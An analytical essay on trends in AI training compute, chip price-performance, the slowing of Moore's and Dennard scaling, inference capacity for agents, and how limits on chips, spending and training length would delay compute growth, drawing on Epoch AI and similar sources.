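The engineering problem was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, needed 280 chips to hold one copy. The chips have to pass results to each other, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, though they expected growth to slow rather than stop.

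Growth in training compute did slow after 2020, to fivefold a year, which is less than half the old rate. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 1% of the compute that the old trend implied for its release date, March 2023. From the same starting point in 2020, the old trend would have produced about 150 times as much compute by 2026 as fivefold growth did. At fivefold growth, compute will reach that level in about 2029, three years later than under the old trend.

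The obstacles proved easier to overcome than the forecast suggested. Lohn and Musser estimated that a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real GPT-4 was released 14 months after their report and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about half that much. They also described an even larger model that would need 83,000 chips for a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI had a system with 200,000 AI chips by 2024, whereas systems with more than 10,000 were rare in 2019. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

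The old trend was too steep to last, but fivefold growth was still enough for rapid progress, so the forecast did not mean that AI was about to stall. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later interpreted the slower growth as a sign of weakening demand for the largest models. That interpretation now looks wrong, because the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

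More recent versions of the cost argument give later dates for a slowdown. In 2022, Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on training one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. *Slowdown After 2028* calls a $140 billion training system borderline plausible for 2028, though that price is for hardware that could train many models. On the same trend, a system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which according to the essay probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

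Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance improves. According to the essay, that is 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold while budgets are still rising. Compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028 at the faster rate, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years at the slower one.

The essay may predict the limit on spending too early, as Lohn and Musser probably did, but reaching that limit would have a severe effect whenever it happened. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts that slower growth in compute will slow AI progress. One reason it gives for the slower growth is that investors can't be sure of the returns. The second phase of xAI's Colossus system needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a system a thousand times larger would probably cost at least a thousand times as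 much.

### The 2023 estimates in late 2026

AI progress has made much of the technical half of the 2023 paper out of date. The paper's lowest estimate was a 16% chance that AI would be cheap enough to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, which they thought performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. At the speed they assumed for Nvidia's H100, matching one brain would take at least 100,000 chips. They gave only about a 20% chance that AI could do a person's work with a thousandth of the brain's compute or less. Today's models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't give each user the 100 or more chips needed to supply a thousandth of the brain's compute.

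They also doubted that AI drivers would match human drivers on cost and quality by 2043. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis, the cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The paper was also too cautious about investment. It described 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales as "blistering", but at that rate sales would still be well under $100 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year. That figure includes buildings and other companies' chips, but Nvidia is the leading supplier. Two of Ngo's favourable shocks have partly arrived, since investment has boomed and AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

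AI has not yet reached the milestone, which requires it to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at the same cost as human workers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, and treats the gap between their performance on tidy and messy work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting.

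Faster progress reduces the risk from shocks because it leaves less time for one to happen. For someone who now expects the milestone around 2031, 12% reflects the paper's own estimates of that risk better than 40% does. The length of the delay also matters, since a three-year setback would still leave AI well ahead of a 2043 deadline.

But AI progress has not made natural pandemics rarer, and the industry still depends heavily on Taiwan. Ngo reasonably expected that a massive increase in chip production would spread the factories out, but so far production of AI chips has grown enormously without ending that dependence.

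The AI industry also has less room than before to take chipmaking capacity from other buyers. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers, so it could in theory expand about a hundredfold by displacing phone and laptop chips. In 2024 and 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 11%, which leaves room for roughly a ninefold increase.

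The estimated 5% chance that a depression would delay AI may now be too low for any given period. AI spending has grown so much since 2023 that a recession far milder than the Great Depression might reduce it.

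## Whether Moore's law has slowed and what that has done to AI chips

Moore's law has slowed, but the date depends on which trend people mean. For about thirty years from the 1970s, transistors became smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient at the same time, so there was little reason to distinguish between these trends. Clock speeds then stalled around 2005, the cost of a transistor almost stopped falling in the 2010s, and density, the trend Moore described, now rises much more slowly than it did. AI chips have kept improving anyway, partly through design changes that each give a one-time gain.

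### The end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. A smaller transistor has less capacitance and can switch faster. The table shows the effect of making it 30% shorter, which is about one generation of progress.

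| | Voltage also falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

Under Dennard scaling, shown in the middle column, each new generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without getting hotter.

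By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage much. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and it leaks more if it turns on at a lower voltage. At room temperature, lowering that threshold by 60 millivolts makes even an ideal transistor leak ten times as much. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1 volt by 2005, and have fallen only slightly since.

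Growth in clock speed slowed first. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz model that year because faster clocks produced too much heat, and twenty years later its fastest chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. AI chips have lower clock speeds. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had a top clock speed of 1.53 gigahertz, and its successor, the A100, reached 1.41.

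Energy per operation has kept falling, but more slowly than before. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and have since taken a little over two and a half years to double.

### Density and cost

Transistor density kept growing at its earlier pace for longer, but it has since slowed. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company was taking closer to two and a half years than two to double density. Nvidia's P100 chip had 25 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016 and its H100 had 98 million in 2022, so density doubled about every three years.

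Since then the pace has dropped further. By TSMC's own figures for a typical mix of circuits, its 3-nanometre process fits 1.3 times as many transistors into a given area as the 5-nanometre process, which entered production in 2020. The 2-nanometre process, in production since late 2025, adds at least another 15%. These names are labels, and no part of the transistor is that small. Together that is about a 1.5-fold increase in five and a half years, when Moore's law would have given almost sevenfold. Much of the shortfall comes from the memory built into the processor. TSMC's standard memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre process and the main version of the 3-nanometre one.

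The decline in cost per transistor slowed earlier. In CSET's *AI Chips*, Khan and Mann (2020) estimated what TSMC would charge to make a chip with as many transistors as the P100 using each of its processes. The price fell from $2,433 with the leading process of 2004 to $453 with that of 2011, halving about every three years. It did not halve again until 2018, when it reached $233, and it then rose to $238 with the 5-nanometre process. Milind Shah of Google dated the stall even earlier, presenting figures at a 2023 conference in which the cost of 100 million logic gates had not fallen since the 28-nanometre process of 2011.

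Transistors account for only a small part of the H100's price. The chip has about five times as many as the P100, so by Khan and Mann's estimate TSMC would charge roughly $1,200 for them, under 4% of the $34,000 price. Memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit make up the rest. A designer who gets more computation out of the same transistors can therefore still lower the cost of computing a lot, even if transistors never get cheaper.

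### How AI chips kept improving

Over the ten years to the H100, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about a thousandfold. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and just 2.5 to better manufacturing.

AI chips have become faster partly by using shorter number formats. A neural network multiplies a huge number of values and usually works despite small errors in them. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter of the area of one for 16-bit numbers, and each number takes half as long to move. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Even if models could work with single bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would take only two more halvings, each of which would roughly double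 speed.

The complex instructions are for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. On an ordinary processor, each instruction performs one or a few operations, and fetching and decoding it use far more energy than the arithmetic. Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction, so the chip incurs the overhead once for many operations. Peak 16-bit speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second in the P100 to 125 trillion in the V100. With later versions of these circuits, the overhead was only 22% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so there is little left to gain this way. Eliminating the overhead completely would save less than a fifth of the total energy.

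Skipping zeros works only if developers first set half of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero in a regular pattern. Many don't, so chips often don't get the factor of 2. Future chips seem unlikely to gain another factor of 2 this way unless models have many more zeros.

Dally's figure of 2.5 for manufacturing probably understates the contribution of Moore's law. The H100 has about eleven times as many transistors as the Nvidia chip of ten years earlier, and its matrix circuits are made of those extra transistors. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) examined specialised chips for several uses, including Bitcoin mining and video decoding, and concluded that most of their improvement depended on better transistors. Specialisation brought a large gain at first and much less afterwards.

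Designers also made chips bigger. The machines that print circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, and the H100, at 814, nearly fills that area. For the Blackwell generation, Nvidia therefore joined two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. It can join four or more, but each die costs money and gives off heat, so adding dies makes a chip faster without changing its speed per dollar much. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, does 8-bit arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast as the H100, according to Epoch AI figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Since the GB300 has two dies, each is only about 25% faster than the single die in the H100, which came out three years earlier.

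Memory and the links between chips have more room to improve. Placing stacked memory next to the processor shortens the distance data travels and allows thousands of parallel connections. The P100 could read about 0.7 terabytes per second from its memory, and the GB300 can read 8. Taller stacks, and more of them, can increase this further, but they are expensive. Nvidia's fastest links used to connect eight chips and now connect 72 in one rack. Nvidia can build larger groups until the cabling, power and cooling become unmanageable.

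### The measured trends

Epoch AI estimates that the speed of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The estimate counts a package with two dies as one chip, so speed per dollar is a better guide to how much computing power developers can afford.

*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) estimated that the price-performance of AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.7 years, or 49% growth a year, but the difference may not reflect a real acceleration. The new estimate's 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes the old figure, and it is based on only twelve quarters of sales.

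Nearly all of that growth came with the switch to Blackwell. Epoch AI puts the rate before mid-2024 at only 6% a year, whereas chips bought in 2025 were on average 91% better value than those bought in 2024. In mid-2024 the industry was between two generations of chips, so someone looking at the data then could easily have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped.

A comparison over nine years gives almost the same rate of improvement in cost-effectiveness as the recent data. After inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year. Other choices of chips and dates give slower growth, and in Epoch AI's longer series, which begins in the early 2010s, cost-effectiveness doubles only every two and a half years.

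Narrower number formats don't explain much of the recent rise, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The correction isn't perfect, though. The GB300 is 50% faster than its predecessor, the GB200, at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit, so it scores higher even though only developers who can use 4-bit numbers benefit.

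The price in price-performance includes the seller's margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Google designs the TPU itself, so its listed price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price also includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, price-performance would jump without any improvement in technology, but cutting margins could not keep raising it indefinitely.

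Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for how quickly leading AI chips are becoming more energy efficient. One is about 40% more computation per watt each year, which would mean a doubling every 2.1 years. The other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. That is roughly 32% more each year, which is closer to the slower rate. Efficiency and price-performance have improved at roughly similar rates over the long run, so each dollar of AI chips draws about as much power as it used to.

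### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster than compute

All of these trends use peak arithmetic speed, which is becoming a worse measure of what AI chips can do. The world's AI chips could together do 4.6 times as much work running AI agents as a year earlier, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). Their computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew only 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as before (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

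The estimate combines sales data with an index that Li created for Epoch AI. As Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It also keeps the workload fixed, so the gap doesn't come from models becoming more efficient.

When a model answers a request, it first processes all the input tokens (word fragments) in parallel, and the speed of arithmetic usually limits this step. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, so the speed of this step depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second.

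Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read them all in about 0.9 milliseconds. This takes the same time for one user as for hundreds, so operators save a lot by serving many users together.

But every user also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for everything it has read, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. An agent working through a large codebase might have 128,000 tokens, which at the same rate would need about 4.5 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, with 140 left after loading the model. That is enough for about 30 such agents, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, enough for about 4,500 agents, or more than 60 per chip.

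So the newer chip can hold about sixteen times as many agents, although it does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. In practice a full rack would be too slow for most users, so the sixteenfold figure is not a measure of the chip's capacity, but it does show that memory can matter far more than arithmetic. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system running agents can run out of memory space and so leave both its arithmetic circuits and its memory bandwidth underused.

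Epoch AI's full index rates the GB300 at about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents, according to Nexithon Technologies. Part of this gain comes from linking more chips together. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, though both use the same silicon. Chips in a larger group need to store fewer copies of the model and can share the work of reading it.

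Faster memory probably explains less of the gap. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold, a ratio of only 1.2. At the time, it expected capacity for running a fixed model to grow at about the same rate as compute, even with long inputs. The November estimate is much more favourable, which suggests that memory space and links between chips matter a lot.

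Software can also get more out of the same chips. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this using recorded sessions of coding agents, according to Nexithon Technologies. When the chips had only their own memory, 60% of the work of processing input was repeated because earlier results had been discarded. Saving those results to shared storage let the same hardware produce 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA has an interest in this result, and an operator that already stores old results efficiently would gain less.

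Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, shows the same split between arithmetic and everything else. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the previous generation's performance in training, and more than ten times its throughput per watt for agents. Both figures are Nvidia's descriptions of its own benchmark results, and the training figure is the best case. Training gains less because its first phase relies heavily on arithmetic. Later phases, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, require the model to write a lot and should benefit more.

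The gap between agent capacity and compute may narrow. Moving from groups of eight chips to racks of 72 is a large step, and once most chips are in such racks, a similar gain would require even larger groups or more memory per chip.

### How much improvement remains

Published estimates of the limits vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) used data on 1,948 graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia's AI chips descend from. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the improvement between 2006 and 2021. Assuming that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, they predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches about 6.7 × 10¹³, which leaves room for a 1.5- to 15-fold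 improvement. This limit applies less to AI chips than to transistors, because the model doesn't cover matrix circuits or narrower number formats.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that processors built with CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors, could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023. The estimate is based on the least energy that a calculation could need for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. If efficiency improves by 29% to 40% a year, chips will reach that physical limit in 16 to 21 years, around 2040. Further improvement may become too difficult or expensive well before then.

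Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a less optimistic 10- to 100-fold improvement over 15 years, which fits chipmakers' plans fairly well. TSMC intends to start production with its next major process, A14, in 2028. It promises about 20% more logic density than its 2-nanometre process and up to 30% less power at the same speed. Spread over three years, that power saving would improve efficiency by about 13% a year, less than half the recent trend. Designers would have to find the rest elsewhere, and they have already largely exhausted the gains from number formats and matrix circuits.

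Cost may become a problem for chipmakers before physical limits do. ASML's newest lithography machines cost about $380 million each, roughly twice as much as the previous type, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors, down from more than twenty companies in the early 2000s. But AI has given chipmakers customers who will pay very high prices for small improvements, so a factory that would have been unprofitable when phones were the main market could be profitable now.

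The argument that chips will keep improving rapidly relies mostly on new ways of arranging transistors. TSMC's 2-nanometre process already wraps each transistor's gate around its channel, which reduces leakage. The next steps include delivering power from the back of the chip, which frees space for wiring on the front, and stacking one transistor on top of another. Stacking could nearly double density without making anything smaller, but chipmakers don't expect to mass-produce stacked transistors until the 2030s, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Chips built for a single AI model could save more energy, but they might become useless when developers change the model's design.

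More radical replacements for silicon circuits, such as computing with light or superconductors, aren't subject to the 200-fold limit. But they would still need the decades of development that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described, so they are unlikely to make up for a slowdown in the next ten years. Better memory, links and packaging are much more plausible, because companies already sell them and the agent figures show how large the gains can be.

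If these gains ran out too, the slowdown would be gradual, with no obvious starting date. At 49% a year, a dollar buys about seven times as much computing speed after five years. At 20% a year, near the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, the same improvement takes eleven years. Buyers could recover some of the loss by keeping chips for longer. According to Epoch AI, the typical leading chip is last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. If slower progress made chips worth using for 50% longer, the hardware cost per year of use would fall by a third. This one-time saving would equal about one year of price-performance growth at the current rate.

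## How much compute growth depends on better chips

If chips stopped getting faster, developers could still raise training compute by using more of them and running them for longer. Since 2018, those two methods together have contributed more to compute growth than faster chips, so a hardware slowdown on its own would slow that growth without stopping it. But training runs probably can't keep getting longer for many more years, and without better chips, adding compute in any other way would be more expensive.

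The most detailed breakdown of compute growth comes from Epoch AI, which studied 63 frontier models released since 2018. It left out fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained a little further, because they reveal less about growth in the main training runs. Where it knew which chip a developer had used, it looked up the chip's peak speed. That speed depends on the number format, so when the developer hadn't published the format, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic if the chip benefited from it and 32-bit if not. It then fitted a constant growth rate to each factor in the breakdown and repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

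| | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates can't simply be added up to give each one a share of the total. Logarithms solve this because they turn multiplication into addition:

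ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 = 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294

Faster chips therefore account for about 27% of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings (0.344 ÷ 1.294). More chips account for 41% and longer training for 33% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

The three growth rates multiply to about 3.6, well below the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly. The gap arises because some developers publish the length of a training run but not the number of chips, or the reverse, so each growth rate describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product of those figures grew 4.27-fold a year, which is not statistically different from the direct estimate.

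Chips also never reach their peak speed in practice, and developers may have learned to get closer to it. For the 22 models with usable data, utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of compute growth. Epoch AI left it out because the evidence was so thin.

The 27% for faster chips is probably low. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which would bring the share from faster chips to about a third. Chip speed rises in jumps, and the earlier start probably captures more of the jump to Nvidia's V100, which was about six times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit arithmetic. But the number of chips matters more among the largest models, accounting for 48% of the growth in the top five by training compute.

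*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also gives chips a larger role. In the ten leading systems, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Summit, the leading system in 2019, had about 28,000 V100 chips. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, about seven times as many, and each was about eight times as fast. If training time grew 1.4-fold a year, as the paper assumes, faster chips account for 37% of the growth in training compute. This is higher than Epoch AI's 27%, perhaps partly because government laboratories such as Summit's owner already had very large systems in 2019, when most AI developers were still training on far fewer chips.

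More recent figures cover companies rather than individual training runs, but they give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. If power capacity is a fair measure of how much hardware OpenAI had, better hardware accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Better chips therefore accounted for about 28% of that growth, although a single quarter in which buyers switched to a new model is weak evidence of a trend.

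### If one source of growth stopped

If all three factors stay on Epoch AI's trends, training a model with a hundred times today's training compute will be possible in about 3.6 years (ln 100 ÷ 1.294). If one factor stops growing, its logarithm is removed from the sum in the divisor, 1.294, and the increase takes longer.

| What stops growing | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a hundredfold rise | Delay |
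|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6× | 3.6 years | none |
| Chip speed | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Training time | 2.4× | 5.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Number of chips | 2.2× | 6.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Chip speed and training time | 1.7× | 8.8 years | 5.2 years |

If chip speed and training time both stopped growing, the delay would be 5.2 years, much more than the 3.0-year sum of the separate delays. Once one stops growing, the other makes up a larger share of the remaining growth, so losing it causes a longer delay.

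These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that developers don't make up for the loss of one factor by increasing another. If chips stopped getting faster, a developer could keep compute growing at the old rate by increasing the number of chips 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. After four years, it would need about four times as many chips as with normal progress.

A complete freeze is also unlikely because chipmakers already have improvements planned. If chip speed grew half as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.19-fold a year, a hundredfold rise in compute would take 4.1 years, only about six months longer. The estimate also depends on the data used. With the growth rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a freeze in chip speed would delay the hundredfold rise by 2.1 years instead of 1.3.

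### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Training time has grown quickly because it started from a low base. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that if it grows 1.4-fold a year, the largest training runs would last about 16 months by 2030. Developers have good reasons to stop lengthening runs well before they reach that point.

One reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline T. If it buys its chips and starts at time S, it can train for T − S, and the chips it can afford improve exponentially at a rate g. The compute it gets is therefore proportional to

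(T − S) × e^(gS)

A developer who starts a training run later gets better chips but has less time to train. For a run that starts at S and ends at T, setting the derivative of total compute with respect to S to zero gives a best training time of T − S = 1/g, where g is the rate of hardware progress. With the report's estimate of g = 0.281, this is 3.6 years, so better chips alone hardly limit training time. Other kinds of progress give developers a much stronger reason to wait. If the developer's budget is also growing, the best training time falls to about nine months.

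Better methods have a similar effect. In an update, Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, and calculated

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years

or 8.6 months. It found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and would reach this limit around May 2027. The 90% confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. The update left out growing budgets because a developer can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

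*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* disputes the theory. It examined 95 training runs and found that they used chips released, on average, about two and a half years earlier. If developers were delaying their runs to get better chips, they would presumably have bought the best ones available. The essay also points out that the theory treats chips as worthless once a run ends, although their owner can use them to train the next model or rent them out. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that they and other researchers didn't plan their runs the way the theory describes.

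These objections are fairly strong, but they mostly concern hardware, which contributes only about a fifth of the rate in the updated calculation. Even if chips didn't improve, methods improving threefold a year would put the limit at 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. Developers can sometimes adopt a new method in the middle of a run, which weakens the limit, but a new model architecture usually requires restarting the run.

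An Epoch AI researcher replied to the essay that developers mainly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing a model late. The researcher still expected training runs to last no more than about a year, as long as hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates. Competition seems to explain developers' behavior better than the mathematical model does, and it also makes runs of several years unlikely. However, a developer with a comfortable lead could train for longer, and so could developers generally if progress across the industry slowed.

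Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year if training runs stopped getting longer at one year, unless developers added chips faster. Runs would reach that length around 2029. At the slower rate, a hundredfold rise in compute would take 4.0 years instead of 2.9.

Developers could respond by building larger data centres or by spreading a training run across several, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. They may also have a lot of spare capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. The real margin is smaller, because that figure excludes the compute for experiments before the final run and assumes each chip's fastest number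 format, which developers often don't use for training. But even tripling the share of a system that a developer devotes to one run would replace about three years of growth in the length of training runs.

Training can take a larger share of computing power only until there is none left to take from other uses. After that, training compute can grow no faster than the total supply. Epoch AI finds that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter, including gains from faster chips, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs stopped getting longer and used a constant share of a supply growing at that rate, training compute would take five years to grow a hundredfold, compared with 2.9 years at the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

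A pause in the growth of the largest data centres may soon test this. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. Until then, a developer that wants a much larger training run than Colossus 2 allows will have to combine sites or run for longer. Epoch AI expects the size of the largest site to return to its earlier trend of doubling every seven months by early 2028, when Meta and others plan to finish larger sites.

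### Faster chips are not the same as cheaper compute

Epoch AI's 27% measures the speed of each chip regardless of its price, so it can mislead about the effects of a slowdown in chip technology. If a new chip is twice as fast and twice as expensive, a developer with a fixed budget gets no more computing power. If a new chip is no faster but costs half as much, the developer can buy twice as many, but Epoch AI's breakdown would attribute the gain to the number of chips.

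AI chips have become both faster and more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold after inflation. Each chip became 1.6 times as fast each year, but each dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed, because the cost per chip, including servers and networking, rose by about 19% a year. The cost estimates are rough, with nine in ten expected to be within a factor of three of the true figure, but the difference between growth in speed per chip and growth in speed per dollar is large.

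*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides the growth in training compute between higher spending and better price-performance. Training compute doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. If Moore's law made chips twice as efficient in that time, spending must have grown eightfold, or almost threefold a year. Korinek assumes the rate of hardware improvement rather than measuring it, but the other estimates give similar results.

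| Estimate | Compute | Spending | Compute per dollar | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, leading systems from 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| Korinek, with Moore's law | 4× | 2.8× | 1.4× | 75% |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |
| Epoch AI, the 2022 training-time report | 3.7× | 2.8× | 1.3× | 79% |

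The estimates for training runs count longer training as spending, because a longer run uses up more of each chip's working life. With that taken into account, they fit Epoch AI's three-way breakdown well. Better price-performance has accounted for between a fifth and a third of the growth, and higher spending by developers has accounted for the rest.

If chip price-performance stopped improving but spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a hundredfold rise in training compute would take 3.7 years instead of 2.9. Keeping compute on its old path would require spending to grow fivefold a year, and after three years each training run would cost nearly three times as much as with normal chip progress. Investors may or may not pay that much, but compute growth would reach any limit on spending sooner.

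*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates that the leading system in June 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. If chips had stopped improving with the generation in Colossus, that system would have to be built from chips like those, whose hardware cost about $35,000 and drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment.

| Leading system in June 2030 | Chips improve as before | Chips stay at the level of Colossus |
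|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 million | 20 million |
| Hardware cost | $200 billion | $700 billion |
| Power | 9 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |

The paper already considers power the most likely obstacle at 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. At 30 gigawatts, the developer would almost certainly have to spread the system over many sites. It would also have to divide the work among ten times as many chips, which makes training less efficient because the chips have to exchange more results. A freeze in chip technology would therefore probably slow growth in the number of chips as well. The simple calculation of a 1.3-year delay leaves this out.

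The comparison may exaggerate the cost, because chips that nobody could improve would probably get cheaper as competitors caught up. The actual systems have also grown faster than the paper expected. It put the leading system at about 1 million H100-equivalents in June 2027, whereas Colossus 2 already has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.)

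Slower chip progress would also have some benefits for developers. Old chips would stay useful for longer, so a developer could combine chips bought over several years in one training run. Training runs could also last a little longer, since developers would have less reason to wait for better hardware. In Epoch AI's model, the limit on their length would rise from 8.6 to 11 months, which would make up for less than a year of growth in chip speed.

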